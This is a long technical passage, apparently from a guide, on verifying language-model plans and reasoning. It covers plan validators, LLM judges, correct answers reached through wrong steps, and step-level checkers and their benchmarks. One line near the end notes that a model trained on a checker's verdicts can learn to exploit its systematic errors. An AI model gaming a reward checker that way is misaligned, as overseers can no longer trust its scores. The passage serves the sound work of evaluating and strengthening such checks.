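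A plan can also pass validation with needless steps. Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which each tower contained two blocks that the model needed. About 58% of its plans were valid, but it found the shortest plan for only 10% of the tasks, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Plans that use software tools can have the same problem. In Shrestha and colleagues' system, for example, validation allows a redundant second lookup of the same city.

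A controller trained on such plans may learn the detours. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), which used VAL to check answers during training, accepted any valid plan for ordinary tasks. Where cost mattered, it also required the plan to match the lowest cost found by a classical planner. An engineer could apply this rule to small orders, where the shortest plan is quick to find, and set a limit for large ones, such as 20% extra distance.

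Other steps cause harm that the formal model doesn't represent. For example, a plan could move another customer's package to the floor to reach the right one. If the goal mentions only the right package, the plan is valid. The engineer could forbid the action or add the other package's position to the goal, but only after thinking of the problem.

The goal can also omit part of the request. Suppose a customer asks for frozen items to be packed last, but the goal only requires all the items to be on the table. A plan that fetches the frozen items first is valid and may be the shortest. The validator's input doesn't include the customer's request, so someone has to compare a sample of goals with the original orders.

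### Plans without a formal model

Many plans, such as travel itineraries and staff rotas, are impractical to model formally. If the requirements are explicit, a program can still check them one at a time. For a trip, it can add up the costs, look up each flight and compare the dates with the request. *TREK* (2026) does this for travel plans and pairs its tasks with a human-verified plan that scores full marks, which shows the checker accepts at least one good answer.

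Such checkers can accept valid plans that exact matching would reject. Google's Natural Plan benchmark has one reference itinerary for each trip-planning task. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) found many itineraries that met every constraint but scored zero, for example because they visited the cities in a different order. Masud and colleagues instead added objectives and tie-breaking rules to each prompt until only one answer was right, which makes exact matching fair.

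Another option is to run the plan in a simulator. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that its planning system, which uses the open-weight model Qwen3 32B, completed 98.5% of 134 tasks in a simulated household. But simulators often check only the final result, so a plan can succeed despite an unacceptable step. A failure may also come from the simulator's interface instead of the plan.

Where neither method is practical, researchers often ask another language model to judge the plan. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) created planning tasks of more than 30 types and gave each task a checklist of requirements. They used GPT-oss-120b to judge the answers to 467 of these tasks. GPT-5.4's plans met 92.35% of the requirements on average, but only 63.17% of the plans met all of them. Most failed plans contained a wrong calculation or assignment, and at most 3.4% failed mainly because of their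 format.

Zhao and colleagues also used such tasks for training. After reinforcement learning on 300 of them, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model produced fully correct plans 47% of the time on TravelPlanner, a separate benchmark, up from 29%. Training on tasks with a clearly defined best answer seemed to work better. It raised the model's average score on three instruction-following tests by 7.1 points, compared with 0.8 for similar tasks with less definite answers.

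These results depend on a judge that can make mistakes. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, and the measured success rate varied by 12 points on a meeting-planning task and by 6.8 points on average across seven task sets. A difference of five points between two labelling models could therefore come entirely from the judge. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with a model judge on 43 of 50 final results and 41 of 50 checks of individual steps. That much agreement may be enough to compare very different systems, but it would let many wrong labels through.

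The reference answers can also be wrong. La Malfa and colleagues inspected Natural Plan and found calendar tasks with several valid answers but only one on record. In the trip tasks, the reference answers count a day of travel as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only for the city of departure, so they lost marks for a reasonable reading of the question. This difference in counting may also explain why GPT-5.4 scored 5% on the trip tasks and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%. Masud and colleagues reduced this risk by specifying such conventions, including whether the start date counts as day 0.

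## Correct answers reached through wrong steps

A plan validator can test every action in a plan because the engineer has written down the rules. Most written reasoning has no such rules, so developers often check only the final answer. Suppose a customer asks for two packs of two. The model writes in a reasoning field that the number of items equals the number of packs plus the number of items per pack, or 2 + 2 = 4. The count is right, but the same rule would give 7 items instead of 12 for three packs of four.

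This solution is a flawed positive. Let a solution have steps s₁, …, sₙ and a final answer a, and let a* be the gold label. The solution is a flawed positive if

a = a*, and at least one step sᵢ is invalid

An answer check compares only the final answer a with the gold label a*, so every solution that ends in 4 gets the same result, whatever its steps. More accurate gold labels would not change this.

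If the engineer trains the controller on the counts alone, the wrong rule does no harm, because 4 is the right label. The rule matters when the steps are the label. Developers often train one model on reasoning written by another, a form of distillation. A model trained on this solution would learn to count packs by adding. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* that such errors can spread through distillation and through benchmarks that use model-written solutions as annotations.

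### Six types of flawed positive

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a small model, Qwen3 4B, after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The researchers collected four solutions to each of 170 maths questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types, and four doctoral students then judged the solutions, using "other" for errors that did not fit the list. They discarded five questions, mostly because they could not judge the solutions with confidence.

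The final list has six types, with 131 cases in total. Most of the examples below are simplified from the paper.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | The model simplifies (x² − 2x)/x = 0 to x − 2 = 0 without checking that x isn't 0. The answer, 2, is right. The same shortcut turns (x² − x)/x = −1 into x = 0, where the fraction is undefined. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | The model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4, which is right. Cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. |
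| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | The model sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for every n. This is true, but three cases don't prove it. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | The model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the right answer, x = 73, on the next line. |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Asked for the largest area of a triangle with a given perimeter, the model assumes that the triangle is equilateral. It is, but the model gives no reason. |
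| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | The model gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x. |

In one of the paper's full examples, a coincidence hides a serious mistake. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model undid six single operations instead of six rounds, so it went back only two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because two rounds return any point to where it started. With five rounds and the same final point, this method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

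The form of the required answer can also hide errors. In another of the paper's examples, a model calculates a probability of 9/20 when the right value is 7/22. The required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 in both cases. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) has a simpler example, in which a reader was on page 60 an hour ago and is now on page 90. The model calculates a speed of −30 pages an hour, drops the minus sign in the next sentence, and correctly concludes that the remaining 120 pages will take four hours.

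The number of flawed positives depends on what counts as invalid. Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisation and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases, and they often involve a claim that is true but unjustified. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower rule that counts a step as an error only if it states something false, so many of those 73 cases might pass. Counting unjustified steps as errors suits a model learning to write proofs, but the narrower rule may be enough for warehouse orders.

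### Where unexplained answers come from

Miracle steps are the most puzzling type because the right answer has no visible source. Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could reach these answers without any reasoning by having it write only the final answer. They collected its top 64 candidates with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at once. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other types of flawed positive.

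They think memorisation is a likely contributor. The model may have seen the question and its answer during training, and may remember the answer but not the derivation. They also consider three other explanations:

- **The problems are easy.** This is unlikely for the competition questions, because the model solved fewer than 20% of them on the first attempt even when it could reason.
- **The answers are easy to guess.** Some of the questions come from AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On these, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time.
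- **The model uses clues in the question to narrow the range.** Mang and colleagues reply that the right answer appeared about as often for olympiad questions, whose answers include formulas and functions and should be harder to narrow down.

The third explanation is harder to dismiss than the other two. The paper prints 13 of the candidates for an AIME question whose answer is 468. Twelve are multiples of 13, as is 468, whereas 13 random numbers would include about one. This pattern looks more like combining numbers from the question than recalling a stored answer. The sample is also small. If the test used the 21 miracle steps in the table, the 20-point gap amounts to about four cases. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as correlational.

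Memorisation can't explain every correct answer reached through wrong steps, because some occur on questions newer than the model. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) tested Mathstral 7B, a 2024 model, on the 2026 AIME. On a question about rolling a die, the model reached the right answer, 754, in 6 of 4,096 attempts, all through wrong reasoning. In one, it added 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and got 7/18 instead of 2/9. Picking a whole number below 1,000 at random would give the right answer about four times in 4,096 attempts, so luck is enough to explain the six.

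The same paper examined 239 correct answers by small models to AIME questions that at least one of the models had never solved. Two stronger models, with some manual review, judged that 231 of the answers (97%) depended on an error in the reasoning. The share is so high because these questions were nearly always too hard for the models, so most of the correct answers were lucky.

A simple formula describes this effect. Suppose a model solves a question properly with probability r, and otherwise reaches the right answer by luck with probability ℓ. The share of its correct answers that are flawed is then

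(1 − r)ℓ / (r + (1 − r)ℓ)

If 1% of solutions with wrong steps still reach the correct answer, the share of correct answers that are flawed depends on how often the model's steps are sound. It is about 1% when half of all solutions have sound steps, but about 50% when only 1% do. An engineer who keeps sampling solutions to each hard order until one matches the gold label may therefore collect many with wrong steps.

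Ling and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the right answers and asked them to explain the steps. Having the answer did not consistently improve the steps the models wrote or their ability to find wrong steps in other solutions.

### Flawed positives from stronger models

Mang and colleagues also tested four stronger models from 2025 on 32 questions. Each model answered every question once, and people judged the solutions.

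| Model | Correct answers | Flawed positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers chose the 32 questions because Qwen3 4B had answered each of them correctly at least once in 32 attempts, and every correct answer was a flawed positive. The set therefore favours questions that are easy to get right for a bad reason, so these rates do not apply to questions in general. For example, one question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The answer is 1, which is easy to guess. Claude found the pair by trial, tried a few others without success and stated that there were no more. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model often left out steps and the annotators found its solutions hard to judge.

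Some earlier models did even worse on olympiad questions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems. When the model reached the right answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1 and 0% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those (16%) contained a false step. The false steps had different effects:

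| Where the false step occurred | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In an attempt that the model later dropped or corrected | 8 |
| In a side remark that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a calculation, without changing the result | 7 |
| In the argument that the answer depended on | 2 |

Only 2 of the 154 correct answers (1.3%) relied on faulty reasoning. One was for a question about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted to its bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but the question was about frequency. The answer was still correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

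The count of 24 is uncertain. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The physicists and the models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of the solutions that both covered. The lead author settled the disagreements and decided the label for 16 of the 24. The labellers could also see the reference answers, which may have made them less likely to notice subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers.

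*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to look for defects in 1,920 solutions that Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model, wrote to 2026 AIME problems. In solutions with the right answer, the panel found an average of 0.99 defects, including 0.17 that it rated fatal. In solutions with a wrong answer, it found an average of 4.86, including 2.31 fatal ones. An average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the solutions with the right answer contained a fatal defect, if the panel's ratings are right. Wang and colleagues did not directly test the accuracy of the severity ratings.

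These results suggest that newer models still make false statements before reaching correct answers, but that the answers seldom depend on those statements. The questions and standards differ too much between the studies to measure the improvement.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

A reward based only on the final answer gives a correct solution the same score whether it relies on a miracle step or a sound derivation. Mang and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The rubrics gave credit for things like checking conditions and justifying each step, and were meant to accept any valid method. The researchers then trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and used its score as the reward.

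On the 2024 AIME, a model trained on the final answer alone solved 26.7% of the problems with both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted in at least one of 1,024 attempts. Training with rubrics raised this share to 62.6%. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, which could have favoured the new method. But human checks of a sample of solutions from both models found no sign that Gemini was more lenient towards the rubric-trained one.

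The mix of errors changed too. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113, while errors that did not affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118. The rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions, which gave it more chances to make small mistakes. For example, it solved the problem about the moving point correctly by using the fact that two rounds cancel out, but then made an arithmetic error while checking the answer.

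These counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks, so they probably understate the remaining errors. The small scoring model also missed errors in 17.6% of the solutions with correct answers that it scored 10 out of 10.

### Errors that the answer never uses

The slip in that final check is an unused error, because the solution had already reached its answer without it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how common such errors are. It used language models to divide 1,260 solutions into steps and link each step to the earlier ones it relied on. For the maths and science questions, another model judged whether each reasoning step was correct. The researchers could then follow the links from a wrong step to see whether it contributed to the final answer.

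Their main result covers three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The published figures are averages over the six combinations of model and test. The last column pools all 8,134 errors, most of which come from GPQA.

| What happened to the wrong step | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| The answer never used it | 79.6% | 82.8% |
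| The answer used it and was still right | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| The answer used it and was wrong | 14.4% | 11.2% |

The first row is the most reliable. The researchers checked 30 of the unused errors by hand and found that only 10% had a missing link to the answer. In 40% of cases the model had switched to a different approach, and in 33% it had noticed and corrected the mistake. The other two rows depend more on which model draws the links. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini for DeepSeek-R1's AIME solutions, the share of unused errors barely changed (from 89.3% to 89.7%), but the share used in right answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share used in wrong answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The researchers also found that about 20% of the flagged errors they checked were not errors.

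These percentages are shares of wrong steps, not of solutions, so they don't contradict the results of Mang and colleagues. A long solution could contain ten errors, nine of which are never used, and still be a flawed positive because of the tenth.

Models that don't reason at length before answering have fewer chances to recover from an error. For Qwen2.5 32B, 63% of the errors on AIME led to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception, since it did not go on to use 90% of its AIME errors.

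The answer format also affects how often wrong steps lead to a correct answer. When Qwen2.5 32B used a wrong step, it still reached the right answer in 3 of 55 cases (5%) on AIME and 102 of 267 (38%) on GPQA, which is multiple choice. A short list of options makes it easier to be right by accident, so the reasoning behind a choice of sensors needs checking even when the choice is correct.

### Which errors spoil a step list

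Studies differ on whether an abandoned attempt makes a solution flawed. Mang and colleagues told their automatic judge to ignore mistakes that the model later corrects. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement, even if the model later withdraws it, and withdrawn statements account for 8 of their 24 cases. The rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

In a step list used as a label, the serious error is an invalid step that the answer depends on. If the engineer leaves it in, the model is trained on a wrong method with a right result. If the engineer deletes it, the remaining steps no longer lead to the answer. An abandoned attempt is easier to handle because the engineer can delete it and the remaining steps still lead to the answer.

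One practical test is to remove the wrong step and everything that relies on it, then check whether the remaining steps still justify the answer. The table applies this test to three lines from the reasoning field of the warehouse order.

| Reasoning | Problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "The product is in bin 2. No, it is in bin 3." | abandoned attempt | delete the first sentence and the "No" |
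| "Bin 3 is the closest bin to the table." (It isn't.) | false side remark | delete or correct it |
| "Items = packs + items per pack = 2 + 2 = 4." | the answer depends on it | reject or rewrite the reasoning, but keep the count |

The false side remark needs attention even though the answer doesn't use it, because the model never corrects it and nothing shows the learner that it is wrong. The abandoned attempt includes its own correction, so it may be worth keeping if the learner is supposed to check its own work. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84% when models explicitly corrected an earlier step.

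An abandoned attempt does harm if it is left in text that gets executed. If the abandoned step "go to bin 2" appears in the warehouse record's list of steps, the cart will drive there before it goes to bin 3. The plan validator will accept this detour, as it does others.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) counts a solution as correct only if its answer matches the reference and a language model finds that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The second condition is meant to remove incomplete solutions and those that reach the right answer by luck, but it is only as reliable as the model that checks the steps.

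## Finding the first wrong step

Flawed positives pass any check of the final answer, so the engineer needs to remove them with a step checker, a model or program that judges the individual steps of a solution. The step checker also makes mistakes, and the quality of the filtered batch depends on which mistakes it makes and how often.

### The task and its score

The checker receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps. It returns the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is sound. Here is the order for two packs of two from the previous section:

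- Step 0: The customer wants two packs.
- Step 1: Each pack contains two items.
- Step 2: Items = packs + items per pack = 2 + 2 = 4.
- Step 3: The count for this bin is 4.

The right output is 2. The task stops at the first error because later steps depend on a false premise, even if they would be valid on their own (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025, *OPV*).

The usual score combines two accuracies. Let S be the share of sound solutions for which the checker returns −1, and F the share of flawed solutions for which it returns exactly the right index. The score is their harmonic mean:

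score = 2SF / (S + F)

Many papers call this F1. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it balanced F1 to distinguish it from the ordinary F1, which combines precision and recall.

Plain accuracy is misleading when most solutions are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions are flawed. A program that always returns −1 is right 95% of the time, but its score is 0 because F is 0. A checker with S = 90% and F = 80% scores 85%, even though it is right only 89.5% of the time.

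Finding the first wrong step is much harder than guessing whether a solution contains a mistake. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculates that the best guess from position alone would find this step in about 19% to 23% of flawed maths solutions. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, found it in 52% of flawed solutions to school maths problems and 33% of those to olympiad problems.

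### Reward models that score each step

A process reward model scores every step between 0 and 1. A program then returns the index of the first step that scores below a threshold, such as the 0.5 used in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

The model learns from labelled steps, which people can label by hand, but this is slow. A faster method cuts a solution off after a step, has a language model finish it many times, and labels the step by how often the endings reach the gold answer. Pandit and colleagues note that this measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

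Such labels do worst on flawed positives. Every continuation of "2 + 2 = 4" ends with the right count, so the wrong rule gets a perfect label. Models can also recover from a mistake without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. On school maths problems, the models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases with the error still uncorrected in the reasoning. Labels based on such continuations would often mark the faulty step as good. On hard problems, a sound step can get a low label because the model can't finish the solution.

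### Models that write a critique

A general language model can also act as a checker if the prompt asks it to comment on each step and then give the index of the first wrong one. This needs no training, and the comments help a person check the verdict.

The comments can be superficial, however. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, examined Qwen3 8B's mistakes as a checker and concluded that the model often seemed to reach a verdict before writing the comment that justified it. In one case, a step simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the model restated the calculation without redoing it and accepted the step. In another, it rejected a correct area of 20 square yards over a quibble about which side of the rectangle was the length.

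The critic that needs the least extra compute would be the model that writes the solution, if its stated confidence fell when it made an error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested this with four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in one model and fewer than 2% in the other three. This may not hold for larger models, but an engineer who uses a model of this size shouldn't rely on its stated confidence to find errors.

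### Calculations and proof checkers

A program can check some steps exactly. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each step of a proof into smaller inferences and has a language model select the suspicious ones. It checks purely numerical claims with SymPy, an algebra program. It translates the others into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and tries to prove either the claim or its negation. If it can do neither in time, the result is "inconclusive".

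As with plan validators, the weak point is the translation. A translation can drop an assumption, reverse an implication, or skip the disputed step. For example, if a solution derives b from a and then c from b, a proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is valid. FaithSieve therefore has a language model score how faithful each translation is, and it ignores results from low-scoring ones.

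On 350 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 alone gave the right result (the first wrong step, or "correct") for 72.3%. The full system, built on the same model, reached 81.4% with this filter. With a looser filter it reached 70.9%, so formal evidence from bad translations was worse than no formal evidence.

Arithmetic checks don't test whether a step uses the right operation. SymPy would accept step 2 of the pack order because 2 + 2 is 4, but the error is in the choice to add. Only a checker that compares the step with the order can find it.

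Programs can also reject too much. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes *ReasonDiag*, a tool that sends logical steps to a solver called Z3 and factual claims to a web search. The tool flags a claim as an error if the search finds conflicting evidence or none, and leaves the user to decide. On warehouse orders, it would flag most statements about what is in bin 3. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by language models, including GPT-6 Astra, and most of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case. The engineer can catch that fault by running a new checker on a few solutions known to be good.

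### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, published in 2024, made finding the first error a standard test. It contains solutions to problems from four sources, ranging from school maths to olympiads, and people marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution.

By December 2025, the benchmark was nearly saturated as a test of whether a solution contains any error. Wu and colleagues found that most models that reason before answering scored above 90%. Finding the exact step was harder, and the best score was about 80%, from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Their F1 combines precision and recall on the sound solutions, so it isn't directly comparable with the score defined above. Wu and colleagues attribute the saturation to the solutions, which came from models that don't reason at length and tend to make elementary mistakes.

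Their own checker, OPV, works on a summary of each long solution, which a language model makes by removing abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. Summarizing avoids false alarms about errors that the answer doesn't depend on, but it could also leave out or correct a faulty step. On a harder set of 2,200 solutions labelled by experts, OPV scored 74.7% for finding the exact wrong step, compared with 64.1% for gpt-oss-120b.

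In the newest ProcessBench result, Theron, who needed a checker for the confidence experiment, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 of the solutions. The model found the first wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and accepted 97 of 100 sound ones, for a score of 90.6%. The test used only the two easier sources, and the model could see a reference solution, which an engineer checking new warehouse orders usually doesn't have.

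### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test checkers on stronger solutions. They collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, most of which ask for a proof, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked 42% of the steps wrong under a strict standard, which counted a step as wrong if it lacked enough justification or built on an earlier mistake.

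The table gives balanced F1 scores for three tasks: judging every step, judging whether a whole solution is sound, and finding the first error.

| Checker | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model) | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
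| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench for finding the first error, and Llama scored 58.0. A good result on easy solutions doesn't carry over to hard ones. The weaker checkers failed because they accepted nearly every step.

The prompt also affects how well a model finds the first wrong step. When GPT-5 judged every step and a program picked the first one GPT-5 had rejected, its first-error score rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points with this method, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B lost almost twelve, so the engineer should try both prompts on the model that will do the checking.

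### Models from 2026

Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5 at judging every step. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 when Wang and colleagues, whose panel of models appeared in the previous section, repeated the Hard2Verify test with the original prompt. With their own longer prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. When Opus flagged a step as wrong, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed 37% of the wrong steps.

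Combining several checkers helps if the method keeps what each one finds. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b that discussed their findings scored 82.3, about 13 points more than the best single copy, at 16% of the cost of one pass by Opus. Majority voting did much worse because the checkers rarely flagged the same step. It found only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, depending on the panel. Accepting every flag from any checker gave most of the benefit of discussion.

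*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's explanation also agreed with the experts' analysis.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
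| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The experts in this study distinguished the first fatal error from slips that a small correction would fix, because a proof's first slip is often trivial. An engineer who wants to reject reasoning only when the answer depends on the faulty step should ask the checker to make the same distinction.

There seem to be no published Hard2Verify scores for the strongest models of late 2026, but there are results on agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had one guess at which step caused a failed run and were right 45% to 50% of the time. The best method without a language model was right 21% of the time.

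Current models do far better when they are told what to look for. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) gave checkers written criteria for how an agent should carry out its task. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an ordinary F1 of 0.97 and Claude Opus 5 0.94. The two tests use different runs, so the difference may have other causes too. Still, it would be sensible to ask a warehouse checker not only whether anything is wrong but also specific questions, such as whether a step multiplies the number of packs by the pack size.

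### Accepting wrong steps and rejecting sound ones

The engineer needs to know both what share of sound solutions a checker accepts and what share of flawed ones it catches. A single score combining the two can't distinguish a lenient checker, which accepts wrong steps, from a strict one, which rejects sound steps. For example, a checker that accepts 96% of sound solutions and catches 38% of flawed ones gets the same score as one that accepts 38% and catches 96%.

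Claude Opus 4.8 was lenient in the proof test, while GPT-5.5 was stricter. In one analysis, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, for example about a conventional omission or a choice of notation. But GPT-5.5 also accepted 112 invalid proofs, so a model can be too strict about small things and still miss serious errors.

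Strictness also varies with the task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that on coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements. Other errors came from accepting partial evidence as full proof. The mistakes of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% to 21%, which suggests that a second checker from another company would catch many of the first checker's mistakes.

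A checker's false alarms add up over a long solution. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and its false alarms are independent, it will reject about 18% of sound 20-step solutions.

An early false alarm can also affect the verdict on every later step. Under the Hard2Verify rule, a step that builds on a wrong step is also wrong. If a checker wrongly rejects step 2 of a correct solution with steps numbered 0 to 9, it may therefore reject all eight steps from 2 onward. Counting rejected steps would then make the solution look mostly wrong.

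False alarms can also cause errors when the engineer sends them back to the model writing the solution. Theron set the confidence stated after a step to 10% and let the model continue. After a wrong step, this raised the share of solutions that recovered by 4 to 23 percentage points compared with a stated confidence of 95%. After a sound step, it made models abandon valid reasoning and lowered the share of problems they solved by up to 23 percentage points.

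### Adjusting strictness

The simplest way to make a checker stricter is to run it several times and accept a solution only if every run accepts it. Kong and colleagues did this with eight runs of a checker they had trained. The share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. The test had 94 proofs, so the two-point loss is about one proof.

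The engineer can reduce false alarms by having the checker review each flag. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that tries to confirm every error it finds and withdraws those it can't. *AndroidFlux* (2026) does the same when finding the first wrong action in phone tasks. There, the review raised the share of flags that were correct from 87.2% to 90.8% and barely changed the share of errors found. *AndroidFlux* prioritizes avoiding false alarms over finding more errors because its later experiments start from the flagged step.

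Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set a limit on false alarms and then try to catch as many flawed solutions as possible. Their system, OSVerify, works in four stages:

1. It splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and asks a model for possible errors in each part.
2. A second prompt takes one proposed error at a time and judges whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.
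3. Repeating this judgement gives each proposed error a probability, and the highest one becomes the solution's score.
4. The system rejects the solution if its score reaches a threshold.

The table shows the share of flawed solutions caught by gpt-oss-120b when it could reject at most 5% of the sound ones.

| Method | Competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 38% | 36% |
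| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second stage | 90% | 62% |

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the labelled test solutions. An engineer would have to choose the threshold on a separate set first, so the false alarm rate on new solutions could exceed 5%.

With an open-weight model, the engineer can also change how strict the checker is by modifying its internal state. Zhou and colleagues recorded this state just before the checker commented on a wrong step. They then computed the difference between the average state before a correct rejection and the average state before a wrong acceptance. Adding this difference to the state during later checks made the checker stricter, and adding a similar vector made it more lenient.

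Applying this to every solution only exchanged one fault for the other. Their improved method, VerifySteer, first estimates from the internal state whether a solution is correct, then makes the checker more lenient or more strict accordingly. With Qwen3 8B on Hard2Verify, it scored 2.2 points higher than sampling several verdicts and keeping the most common one, and used a seventh of the computing power. Phan and colleagues also made models better or worse at finding mistakes by adjusting the models' internal state.

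If the checker's verdicts are used as a training reward, the pattern of its errors matters as well as their number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a model can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones.

### How many flags are right

How often a flag is right depends on how common flawed solutions are. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 solutions with correct final answers, and the checker flags 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. If 20% of the solutions are flawed, it flags 160 of the 200 flawed solutions and 80 of the 800 sound ones. So 160 of the 240 flags are right, and 40 of the 760 unflagged solutions, or 5.3%, are flawed. The table repeats the calculation for other percentages of flawed solutions.

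| Flawed at the start | Flags | Flags that are right | Solutions kept | Kept solutions still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 40 (30%) | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
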